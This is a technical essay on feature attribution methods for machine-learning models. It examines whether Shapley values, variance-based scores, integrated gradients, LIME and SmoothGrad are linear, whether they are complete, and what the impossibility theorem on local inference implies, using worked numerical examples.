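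The argument also covers only one input at a time. To summarise a dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square of the scores, because positive and negative scores would cancel in a plain average. The root mean square is not linear. If two activations have scores of 1 and −1 for every input, each has a root mean square of 1, but the sum of their scores has a root mean square of 0. Dataset scores therefore can't be carried over to new axes the way single-input scores can.

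### Building up from indicator functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how tightly the usual axioms constrain a method when the model is nearly linear. A smooth model is the sum of a tangent plane and a remainder. Linearity lets us score the two separately, and completeness and the dummy axiom fix the scores for the plane. In the running example, with the tangent plane at (1, 1),

$$f = 4 + 3(x_1 - 1) + 2(x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$$

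With a zero baseline, the plane contributes 3 to the first feature's attribution and 2 to the second's. Methods can differ only in how they divide the remainder's −1 between the two features, and both Shapley values and integrated gradients subtract 0.5 from each attribution.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity from these axioms and begin with indicator functions, models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, for example, the box might contain the points where $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$ and $x_2$ between $c$ and $d$. They give $x_1$ a score of $d - c$ if it lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. They score $x_2$ the same way, using $b - a$. Their reasoning is that the condition on $x_1$ matters more when the box covers almost the full range of $x_2$.

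A fine grid of boxes, each weighted by the model's value there, approximates any continuous model. By linearity, the scores of the weighted boxes add up to the scores of the approximation. A continuity assumption ensures that as the approximations converge uniformly to the model, their scores converge to the model's scores. The result is the score from earlier, the model's average over all values of the other features, which is 3 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$ in the running example.

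Other scores for the boxes produce other methods. In general,

$$\phi_j(f) = \int f\,d\mu_j$$

where the measure $\mu_j$ assigns to each box the score chosen for it. By a classical result, the Riesz–Markov theorem, every method that is linear and continuous in this sense has this form. Decision trees and random forests are already finite sums of boxes, so for them linearity is enough.

This approach determines the form of the scores, but whoever scores the boxes still chooses the method. The scores suggested above are questionable because they can credit a feature that the model ignores.

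The continuity assumption also excludes integrated gradients. As $n$ grows, the function $\sin(n^2(x_1 - x_2))/n$ shrinks to zero everywhere. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $n$ and $-n$, and so are its integrated gradients scores. Shapley values with a single baseline point satisfy the assumption because they are weighted sums of the model's outputs at finitely many points.

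### From unique to right

Neither Shapley's theorem nor Young's is a reason to want attributions to be linear in the model. Shapley's theorem is about games, and it applies equally to every payoff. Sundararajan and Najmi list several versions of the Shapley value used to explain models, and argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They tested some of these versions on a linear model of diabetes progression that uses three of the ten available features. The version with a single baseline point gives the seven unused features zero, while the conditional version gives them nonzero scores, even though each is the unique Shapley value of its own game. Variance-based Shapley values also satisfy all of Shapley's and Young's axioms for the variance game, but they are not linear in the model.

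Uniqueness also depends on which games the axioms cover. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms single out his value among games where an extra player never lowers the payoff, but not among games where an extra player always raises it. The second class has no null players, so splitting the total equally also satisfies every axiom. Sun and Sundararajan characterised integrated gradients without proportionality, an axiom that economists had criticised as unnatural, by considering only multilinear functions.

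Some of the axioms look more like conveniences than reasons to want the scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that there is a single best attribution method. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one reader saw no need for completeness. Someone replied that scores without some bound hardly seem like attributions, but was not "particularly confident" of this.

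The argument for linearity is that scores should preserve any linear structure in the model. This is a good reason to want separability, but it doesn't settle how to divide an interaction. In the running example, a method could divide the interaction 2 to 1, in proportion to what the features contribute alone, for scores of 2.67 and 1.33. Linearity forbids this because each feature gets a half when the product $x_1x_2$ is taken by itself.

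The disagreement is about whether a feature's credit for an interaction should depend on the other feature's separate effect. If the coefficient of $x_2$ rose from 1 to 5, the proportional rule would cut the score of $x_1$ from 2.67 to 2.29, even though $x_1$ would still add 2 to the payoff alone and 3 after $x_2$. Marginality rules this out, and it is easier to defend than linearity because it concerns how a feature changes the payoff, not how explanations of different models add up.

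## What is lost when attributions no longer add across models

People rely on linearity, even though it may be hard to justify as a requirement. With linear scores, they can explain an ensemble one model at a time, or compare two classes by subtracting one list of scores from another. Variance-based Shapley values are not linear, so they don't support either use.

In the examples below, a positive variance score means that fixing the feature reduces the output's variance. Except in the running example and one example with correlated features, the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so in a linear model each feature's variance score is its squared coefficient.

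### The covariance between two models

Fix the features in $S$ and let the others vary. For any two models,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f+g] = \mathrm{Var}[f] + \mathrm{Var}[g] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[f,g]$$

The variance game for $f+g$ is therefore the sum of the variance games for $f$ and $g$ and twice a covariance game, whose payoff is

$$c(S) = \mathrm{Cov}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}),\, g(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The Shapley value is linear in the game even when the game isn't linear in the model, so the scores break up in the same way:

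$$\phi_i(f+g) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(g) + 2\,\phi_i(c)$$

Here $\phi_i(c)$ is positive if fixing the feature reduces the covariance.

Take the two parts of the running example, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. With each feature at 0 or 1 with equal probability and the input (1, 1), their covariance is:

| Fixed features | Covariance |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| $x_1$ | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 |
| both | 0 |

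Fixing $x_1$ reduces the covariance by 0.125 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, an average reduction of 0.3125. Fixing $x_2$ increases the covariance by 0.125 if it comes first and reduces it by 0.25 if it comes second, an average reduction of 0.0625. Doubling these averages gives 0.625 and 0.125, the amounts by which the scores for the whole model (1.72 and 0.47) exceed the summed scores for its parts (1.09 and 0.34).

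The separate scores of two models don't determine the score of their sum. For example, $x_1$ and $-x_1$ have the same score, but adding $x_1$ to each gives models with scores of 4 and 0.

### Ensembles

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes linearity as "essential for rapidly calculating" SHAP values for ensembles, provided that every model uses the same background data. For example, an ensemble that averages the models $4x_1$ and 0 outputs $2x_1$. At $x_1 = 1$, the prediction game gives the two models scores of 4 and 0, and their average, 2, is the correct score for the ensemble. The two models' variance scores are 16 and 0, which average 8, but the ensemble's variance score is 4.

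Dividing by 4 instead of 2 would fix this case, because halving a model's output quarters its variance. But for an ensemble of two copies of $2x_1$, dividing by 4 gives 2 instead of 4, because it leaves out the covariance between the copies, which contributes the other 2. Calculating the attributions correctly from the parts of a 100-model ensemble would require 4,950 covariance games as well as 100 variance games, so it is simpler to explain the whole ensemble from scratch.

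When the models are linear in the input, the error from plain averaging equals the variance of the feature's coefficient across the ensemble. For coefficients of 4 and 0, the error is 4. The averaged scores therefore mix how much the ensemble relies on a feature with how much its members' coefficients differ.

In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so their contributions often partly cancel. If $x_1$ has variance 1 and one stage contributes $3x_1$ and the next $-x_1$, their variance scores sum to 10, but the combined model, $2x_1$, has a score of 4.

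### Direction

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the prediction game's score for feature $i$ in a linear model with independent features, which is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, the model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has scores of 3 and −2 at the input (1, 1). Its variance scores are 9 and 4, the same as for $3x_1 + 2x_2$. A doctor using the flu model's variance scores therefore couldn't tell which symptoms counted against the diagnosis.

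Gajewski and colleagues deliberately derive the variance from conditions that include "sign independence", which treats deviations above and below the mean alike. In a linear model, the feature's own value also doesn't affect the variance score if the size of the perturbations stays the same. The variance score of $x_1$ is 9 whether $x_1$ is 0.1 or 3, while its prediction score rises from 0.3 to 9.

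Variance-based scores can still be negative, but the sign means something else. In the reversed variance game that Delbianco and Tohmé use, where the features in $S$ are the ones that vary, a linear model gives feature $i$ a score of

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, f(X))$$

*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) proves the general version, that the Shapley value assigns each quantity in a sum of random quantities its covariance with the total. Adding a quantity to a group increases the group's variance by the quantity's own variance plus twice its covariance with the group's sum. The Shapley value averages this increase over all orders of adding the quantities. Any other quantity comes earlier in half of the orders, so the average includes each covariance once, and these covariances plus the quantity's own variance equal its covariance with the total.

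If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, the scores for $3x_1 - 2x_2$ are 4.2 and −0.8. The scores for $3x_1 + 2x_2$ are the same if the correlation is −0.8. In both cases the variation in $x_2$ partly cancels the variation in $x_1$, but raising $x_2$ lowers the output of the first model and raises the output of the second.

Direction matters when researchers check an attribution by intervening on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 32,768 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. It averages each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 held-out examples and uses these averages for every comparison that involves direction. Because positive and negative values can cancel in an average, it also reports how often a feature's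 score has its majority sign.

Even a signed score only describes the change from the baseline. Kumar and colleagues give the example of $2 - (x-1)^2$ at $x = 1$, where the average output is 0 and the feature's score is 2. The positive score might encourage someone to raise $x$, but the output is already at its maximum, so raising $x$ would lower it.

### Contrasts

People usually want explanations to answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", according to a review of social science research that Kumar and colleagues cite. For a classifier, the natural way to answer is to explain the difference between the outputs for P and Q.

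Suppose the two outputs are $3x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 - x_2$. Their difference is $2x_2$, so only $x_2$ affects which class scores higher. At (1, 1), the prediction scores are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and subtracting them gives the right answer, (0, 2). The variance scores are (9, 1) for both outputs. Subtracting them gives (0, 0), which misses $x_2$, whereas the variance scores computed directly from the difference are (0, 4).

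With 1,000 classes, 1,000 sets of scores from a linear method are enough to compare any of the 499,500 pairs of classes. With variance scores, each pair requires either a new calculation or the covariance scores for that pair.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, it seeks to explain the logit (the raw score a model gives to a possible next word) of "are" minus the logit of "is". Neurons that raise both logits equally have no effect on this difference. With integrated gradients, one of the methods the paper uses, scoring neurons for each logit separately and subtracting the results would give the same scores as explaining the difference directly, as long as all the calculations used the same path.

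### Units

Suppose a model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. Converting its output to dollars multiplies the prediction scores by 1,000 and the variance scores by 1,000,000. The variance scores are then in squared dollars, which are awkward for explaining a price.

The change in units is the easiest loss to repair, since anyone who knows the conversion factor for the output can square it to convert the scores. Dividing each score by the total variance removes the units, and Delbianco and Tohmé report such shares. But shares don't show the overall size of the effects. The models $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $0.3x_1 - 0.2x_2$ have identical shares, although the second model's output moves a tenth as much.

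Squaring also exaggerates the gaps between features. For $10x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), the second feature has 9% of the total prediction score but 1% of the total variance score. Taking square roots would restore the original units and the 10 to 1 ratio, but the roots would not sum to the standard deviation of the output. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the roots are 3 and 2, which sum to 5, while the standard deviation is about 3.6.

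### Computation

Fast algorithms for tree models use linearity twice. An ensemble's output is a weighted sum over trees, and a tree's output is a sum over leaves, so an algorithm can score each leaf separately and add up the results. According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026), the fastest known method for computing exact Shapley values takes time proportional to $LD$ for a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$.

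The variance is the average of the squared output minus the square of the average output. For a single tree, the first term is no harder to compute than the average output, because each input reaches exactly one leaf and squaring the output only squares the leaf values. The second term is harder because several leaves contribute to the average when some features vary, and squaring that average produces a term for every pair of those leaves.

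*Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) deals with the same squared averages when dividing up $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a model explains. Its algorithm, Q-SHAP, takes time proportional to $L^2D^2$ per input for a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. With 64 leaves and a depth of 6, $L^2D^2$ is 147,456, compared with 384 for $LD$, though actual running times also depend on constant factors.

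An ensemble adds a term for every pair of trees, or 124,750 pairs for 500 trees. In *qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a software package based on Q-SHAP, boosted trees avoid this expansion. Let $r$ be the error that the earlier trees leave at one data point, $m$ the next tree's output and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The next tree changes the squared error by

$$\alpha^2 m^2 - 2\alpha r m$$

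which involves only one tree's output, because $r$ is just a number.

The shortcut can make the explanation of a single data point depend on the order of the trees, because it computes the error $r$ from the earlier trees' full predictions, as if none of their features were missing. Suppose that the first tree outputs $x_1$, the second outputs $x_2$, each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learning rate is 1. At the input (1, 1) with a true value of 2, the squared error falls from 4 to 1 after the first tree and to 0 after the second. The shortcut credits $x_1$ with 3 and $x_2$ with 1, and reversing the trees would reverse the credit. The Shapley values for the finished model's squared error are 2 and 2. In this example, averaging over all four possible inputs removes the difference if the true value is always $x_1 + x_2$.

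Non-linear scores don't have to be slow to compute. The ranking method in *TreeGrad-Ranker* gives up linearity but uses gradients whose computation time is proportional only to the number of leaves.

### Absolute SHAP values

Common practice is already partly non-linear. To find which features matter across a dataset, practitioners average the absolute SHAP values over many inputs and often discard the features with the lowest averages, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) describes. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also stops the scores from adding across models.

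The table compares three kinds of score when each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The signed scores are for the input (1, 1). In the ensemble and contrast rows, the first entry combines the separate scores and the second is the correct score.

| Task | Signed SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP | Variance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double $2x_1$ | 2 becomes 4 | 2 becomes 4 | 4 becomes 16 |
| Average $4x_1$ and $-2x_1$ | 1; correct: 1 | 3; correct: 1 | 10; correct: 1 |
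| Explain $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 3 and −2 | 3 and 2 | 9 and 4 |
| Subtract $3x_1 - x_2$ from $3x_1 + x_2$ | (0, 2); correct: (0, 2) | (0, 0); correct: (0, 2) | (0, 0); correct: (0, 4) |

Mean absolute values keep the original units, but they generally can't be combined across models to give the correct score for an ensemble or contrast. Adding them can give a score that is too high, though never too low, since $|a + b|$ is at most $|a| + |b|$. This can be avoided by keeping the signed values for every input, combining them across models, and taking absolute values last. Variance-based scores can't be corrected this way because they have no underlying signed values.

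Attributions also stop adding up to the output once their absolute values are taken. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the absolute values sum to 5, while the average size of the output is 3 and its variance is 13. Jiang and colleagues point out that averages of absolute attributions don't exactly divide up a model's goodness of fit. In a model of mobile-phone prices, Delbianco and Tohmé found that the usual shares based on absolute SHAP values gave ratings, storage and battery less combined credit than the share of prediction variance these three features produce on their own.

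### Logits and probabilities

Even with a linear method, the user has to decide which output to explain. Many two-class classifiers compute a logit $z$, the logarithm of the odds, and convert it to a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Scores that are linear in the logit are not linear in the probability.

Take $z = 4x_1 + 2x_2$ with the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline:

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
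|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| $x_1$ | 4 | 0.982 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 |

The Shapley values are 4 and 2 for the logit, but about 0.30 and 0.20 for the probability. The model has no interactions on the logit scale, yet on the probability scale each feature adds less when the other is already present. As separate models, $4x_1$ and $2x_2$ would raise the probability by 0.482 and 0.381, a total of 0.863, but the combined model raises it by only 0.498.

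Boosted classifiers usually sum their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale, so a user can add the trees' attribution scores to explain the log-odds but not the probability. If a random forest averages its trees' probabilities, the user can average the scores to explain the probability but not the log-odds.

When a probability is already near 1, another feature can raise it only slightly. In the table, adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ raises the logit by 2 but the probability by only 0.016. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examines models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, and finds that explaining the probability compresses the attribution scores. It addresses this by explaining the log-odds instead, which requires no extra runs of the model because the log-odds can be calculated from the probabilities already collected.

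When the logit is additive, switching from the logit to the probability changes the sizes of the Shapley values but not their order, because the feature that adds more to the logit also adds more to the probability, whichever other features are present. Interactions between features remove this guarantee, and language models have many of them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used integrated gradients to rank the words and word fragments of 120 prompts by their effect on each generated word, separately for the word's logit, probability and log probability. The rank correlations between the three versions were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

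Even when attributions are computed in log-odds, there is more than one way to average over missing features. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the log-odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives 1.05. Only averaging the log-odds directly is linear in the model's log-odds.

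The best scale depends on the question. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, note that probabilities are often easier for non-technical colleagues to understand. To look for data errors, they explained the loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. In the data for a mortality model, they recorded some people's weights in pounds instead of kilograms. The scores for the model's output kept roughly their usual shape, which made the error hard to spot. The scores for the loss revealed the error among people who had died, but not clearly among survivors.

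### What survives, and who is affected

A method can give up linearity and keep Shapley's other axioms, but those axioms alone don't guarantee useful scores. Kumar and colleagues consider a rule that gives zero to features the model ignores and divides the total equally among the rest. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at (1, 1), it would give both features 0.5. They conclude that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores on additive models. That conclusion seems too strong, because variance-based scores are separable when features are independent, even though they aren't linear in the model.

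They also give zero to any feature that the model ignores, if the features vary independently. But a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Bhattacharjee shows that even ordinary SHAP values can be zero for a feature on every input in the data when the model depends on that feature, because the calculation also uses unrealistic inputs, where the model may behave differently. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over inputs in which each feature's value is drawn independently makes it safe to discard a feature with a small score.

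The scores still add up to the variance of the output. In the related method of Shapley effects, the scores are never negative and sum to 1, according to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021).

Averaging over inputs also remains valid. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proves that a weighted average of Shapley values for neighbouring inputs is itself a set of Shapley values. The proof needs only linearity in the game, so it also covers variance-based scores, which a user can average over patients but not over models.

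Changing the units doesn't change how features rank, and for some users a ranking is enough. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical features into ranges. The sizes of the SHAP values changed by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise, but the top three features stayed the same. The grouping would not have affected a user who wanted a shortlist, but it would have given different numbers to one judging how much age mattered. Variance scores are also better for making a shortlist than for judging size, although their ranking ignores direction. In $2x_1 - 3x_2$, they rank $x_2$ first even if the user wants features that raise the output.

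The losses matter most to people who combine or compare explanations, such as a developer who replaces one model in an ensemble or a researcher who asks why a language model preferred one word to another. They also matter to a rejected loan applicant who needs to know what counted against the application. Someone investigating why a model's output is unstable has less need to know whether a feature raised or lowered it. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the average input, (0, 0), both prediction scores are zero because the output equals its average, but the variance scores are still 9 and 4.

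## The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Linear methods produce scores that add across models, which makes them easy to combine, but the scores are of little use if they don't show how a model behaves. In January 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem in PNAS about what a user can infer from attribution scores. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input.

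In this theorem, "linear" means separable, so the result isn't directly about linearity in the model. Whether it also counts against linearity in the model depends on the proof.

### Attribution scores as a test

Suppose an attribution method gives a positive score to a loan applicant's savings in a bank's model, and the applicant wants to know whether slightly higher savings would raise the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is a set of models $F_0$, such as those whose output falls as savings rise within a distance $\delta$ of the current value. The alternative, $F_1$, could be the models whose output rises there. The applicant sees the scores $\Phi(f)$ but not the model $f$, and follows a rule $h$ that gives the probability of deciding for the alternative.

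As in medical testing, specificity is the probability of a negative result when the null hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the alternative is true. Both are taken for the worst model in the set:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

Someone who ignores the scores and decides for the alternative with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on complete and separable scores can do better:

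$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$$

The theorem assumes that the possible models include piecewise-linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

### Bending the model away from the input

For a model with one feature, completeness alone determines the score:

$$\phi(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

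The proof keeps the model's behaviour near $x$ fixed and changes the model elsewhere so that the average output gives any chosen score. In the example below, the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Each model joins the listed outputs with straight lines.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
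| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rising, bent | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 |
| Falling, bent | 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | −2 |

The first two models make the same prediction and have the same score, but one rises near the input and the other falls. Any rule the user follows must therefore return "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$, so they sum to at most 1.

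The argument extends to more features by using a separable model, meaning one without interactions. In such a model, one can adjust each feature's function separately to match the whole list of scores.

The models can be simple. A network can compute the falling model, $1.22x - 2.22\max(0, x - 0.9)$ with rounded coefficients, using a linear term and one hidden unit. The outputs can also be small. If we halve the first two models, every output in the table is between 0 and 1, as for a probability, and both scores become 0.5.

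The baseline matters more. If only 1% of its probability lies outside the neighbourhood, the model's output must change by an average of 100 units there to move the score by 1. If outputs are limited to between 0 and 1, changing the model there could move the score by at most 0.01.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in each set, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with an average-case result for models of the form $ax^n - x$, where a complete method's score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

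Such a range arises, for example, with the input 1, a baseline of 0 and a random $a$ between 0 and 2. The score is $a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $an - 1$. They have opposite signs when $a$ is between $1/n$ and 1, which has probability $(1 - 1/n)/2$. This is 25% for $n = 2$ and 45% for $n = 10$, and approaches 50% as $n$ grows. In every such case, the score is negative although raising the feature slightly would raise the output.

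This family of models is still artificial, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets and explained outputs for 20 test examples. One task was recourse, where a user wants to know which way to move a feature to improve the output. The other was to identify spurious features by checking whether the output responds to a feature near the input.

SHAP and integrated gradients often did about as well as random guessing. The gradient and LIME did better in some experiments, but in others no method beat guessing. Eighty networks are enough to show that the problem isn't confined to specially built functions, but a bank couldn't use them to estimate how often it would occur with its own model. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient or LIME, because neither is complete, so their failures need another explanation.

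### Completeness, distance and linearity

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), for example, describes the theorem as a limit on methods that satisfy linearity. That description is accurate only if "linearity" means separability. The paper proves a separate result about ranking correlated features.

Linearity in the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure. The theorem also covers the egalitarian least core, which is not linear in the model. The gradient is linear in the model but still gives different scores to the rising model (1) and the falling model (−1). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient passes a test of local behaviour if the neighbourhood is small enough.

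How small the neighbourhood must be for the gradient to be right depends on the model. For example, the function $x - 0.02\sin(100(x-1))$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.02. Its output rises from about 0.89 to 1.11 between $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1.1$, but its slope at 1 is −1. The gradient therefore describes the function correctly very close to 1 but has the wrong sign for the change from 0.9 to 1.1.

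Completeness causes the problem because it ties the scores to the output at the baseline. Separability only extends the problem to each feature. A method that divided $f(x) - f(x')$ in proportion to the features' slopes at the input would be complete but not separable. For slopes of 3 and 1 and a total of −8, the scores would be −6 and −2. A user could tell that the first slope was three times the second, but both scores would be negative even though both slopes are positive.

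Moving the baseline can solve the problem without giving up completeness or linearity. With a baseline of 0.9, at the edge of the neighbourhood, Shapley values and integrated gradients are 0.1 for the rising model and −0.1 for the falling one, which are the correct changes in output between 0.9 and 1. But a nearby baseline can still fail. If it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the average output is 1 for both models, so both get an attribution of zero. Gajewski and colleagues also read the theorem as a warning about distant data. VARSHAP perturbs features only near the input, but it uses variance as its value function, so its attributions don't show whether the slope is positive or negative.

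### LIME and SmoothGrad

Two other popular methods are linear in the model but not complete. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Since gradients and averages both preserve sums, its scores do too. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare it with a version of LIME that draws Gaussian noise around the input and fits a linear surrogate without weighting the samples. With enough samples and the same noise, the two methods give identical scores. If the noise is independent across features with variance $\sigma^2$, these are

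$$\phi_i(f) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big[a_i, f(a)\big]}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the noisy input. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so the covariance for $f + g$ is the sum of the covariances for $f$ and $g$. In the running example, the scores are 3 and 2, the same as the gradient's, so the method isn't complete.

With a standard deviation of 0.05, SmoothGrad gives 1 for the rising model and −0.95 for the falling one. It also gives almost exactly 1 for the model with the small wiggles, because their slopes cancel in the average. Gaussian noise rarely lands far from the input, so for a one-feature model with outputs between 0 and 1, changes to the model more than three standard deviations from the input can move the score by at most about 2% of its largest possible value.

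Agarwal and colleagues prove that more noise makes the scores change less from one input to the next, but it also makes the scores depend on more distant parts of the model.

LIME's standard software for tabular data instead splits each feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each sample, it picks a range at random for every feature and draws a value from it. It then fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs, using indicators of whether each sampled value falls in the same range as the input's. Neither the samples nor their weights depend on the model, so the scores are again linear in it unless LIME uses the outputs to select features. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with two functions and their sum, and the scores for the two functions added up to the scores for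 the sum, apart from sampling noise.

Linearity lets Garreau and von Luxburg analyse a small error in the model separately and prove that the error changes the scores only slightly. The gradient has no such guarantee, as the wiggles show.

But this version of LIME is barely local. By default, a sample that falls in none of the input's ranges still gets about half the weight of one that falls in all of them. With a single feature, the score is the average output in the input's own range minus the average output in the other three ranges. If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2, both scores are positive, 0.6 for the rising model and 0.4 for the falling one. Bending the models further would make the scores equal.

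The table compares the scores for both models at the input 1.

| Method | Linear in the model | Complete | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and integrated gradients, baseline 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Egalitarian least core, baseline 0 | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients, baseline 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient | Yes | No | 1 | −1 |
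| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 0.05 | Yes | No | 1 | −0.95 |
| Tabular LIME, data from 0 to 1.2 | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average over the other features | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the method that Taimeskhanov and Garreau build from indicator functions. With only one feature there is nothing to average over, so the score is the model's output. Giving up completeness therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores carry local information. For that, they have to depend on how the output changes near the input, and not too heavily on what it does elsewhere. Linear methods can meet both conditions, although linearity has its own limitation, since a linear method gives all-zero scores to some games.

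### Replies and further limits

*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that the theorem tests SHAP unfairly, because a SHAP value describes a single point while the questions concern a neighbourhood. It proposes tracking a feature's SHAP value as the feature changes. This works exactly in a model without interactions, because the average output stays the same and any change in the SHAP value is a change in the feature's own function. For the falling model, the SHAP values at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 1.1, 1 and 0.9, which show the fall. However, running the model at the same three inputs would also show it, without SHAP.

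*InstaSHAP* argues that SHAP's real weakness is interactions between features, and that the existing tests can't reveal it because they move one feature at a time. But interactions can make the remedy fail even when only one feature moves. In the model $x_1x_2$, suppose that the features are independent and that $x_2$ averages 3 in the data but equals −1 in the input. Raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the output by 1 but raises the SHAP value of $x_1$ by 1, because that value also depends on the average of $x_2$.

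A broader reply is that complex models cause the problem, rather than any property of the method. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows what class of models to expect and sees one prediction. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of other inputs, that the prediction alone could not. This is a weak requirement, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

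SHAP fails to beat random guessing for decision trees of unlimited depth. At a given input, SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can isolate any finite set of other points in tiny leaves and produce any predictions there without changing the SHAP values. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's own function.

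The gradient also fails, although it isn't a complete method. Günther and colleagues show that it is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and even for functions that differ from a straight line only by tiny wiggles. This doesn't contradict the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' framework, where the neighbourhood can shrink to suit the model. It fits the experiments, in which the gradient didn't always beat guessing. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, because all these negative results hold for any finite number of them.

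Both methods become informative for simpler models. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so a large enough sample can use up all of them and leave no room to adjust the SHAP values. Gradients become informative if both the model's slope and the rate at which it changes are limited. If a one-feature model has a slope of 1 at the input, and the slope changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the model must be increasing within 0.2 of the input on either side. A user who knows the limit on the slope's rate of change can work out how far from the input to trust the gradient.

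Some impossibility results don't involve local behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers equally good models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. No single ranking can match both models, stay the same when one replaces the other, and order every pair of features. The result doesn't depend on linearity or any condition on how the scores sum, and its proof is machine-checked.

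### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then, if possible, run the model repeatedly to solve it. Two runs are enough to find out whether raising a feature from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output. The falling model outputs 1 on the first run and 0.9 on the second, so raising the feature lowers the output, regardless of the model's output at the baseline.

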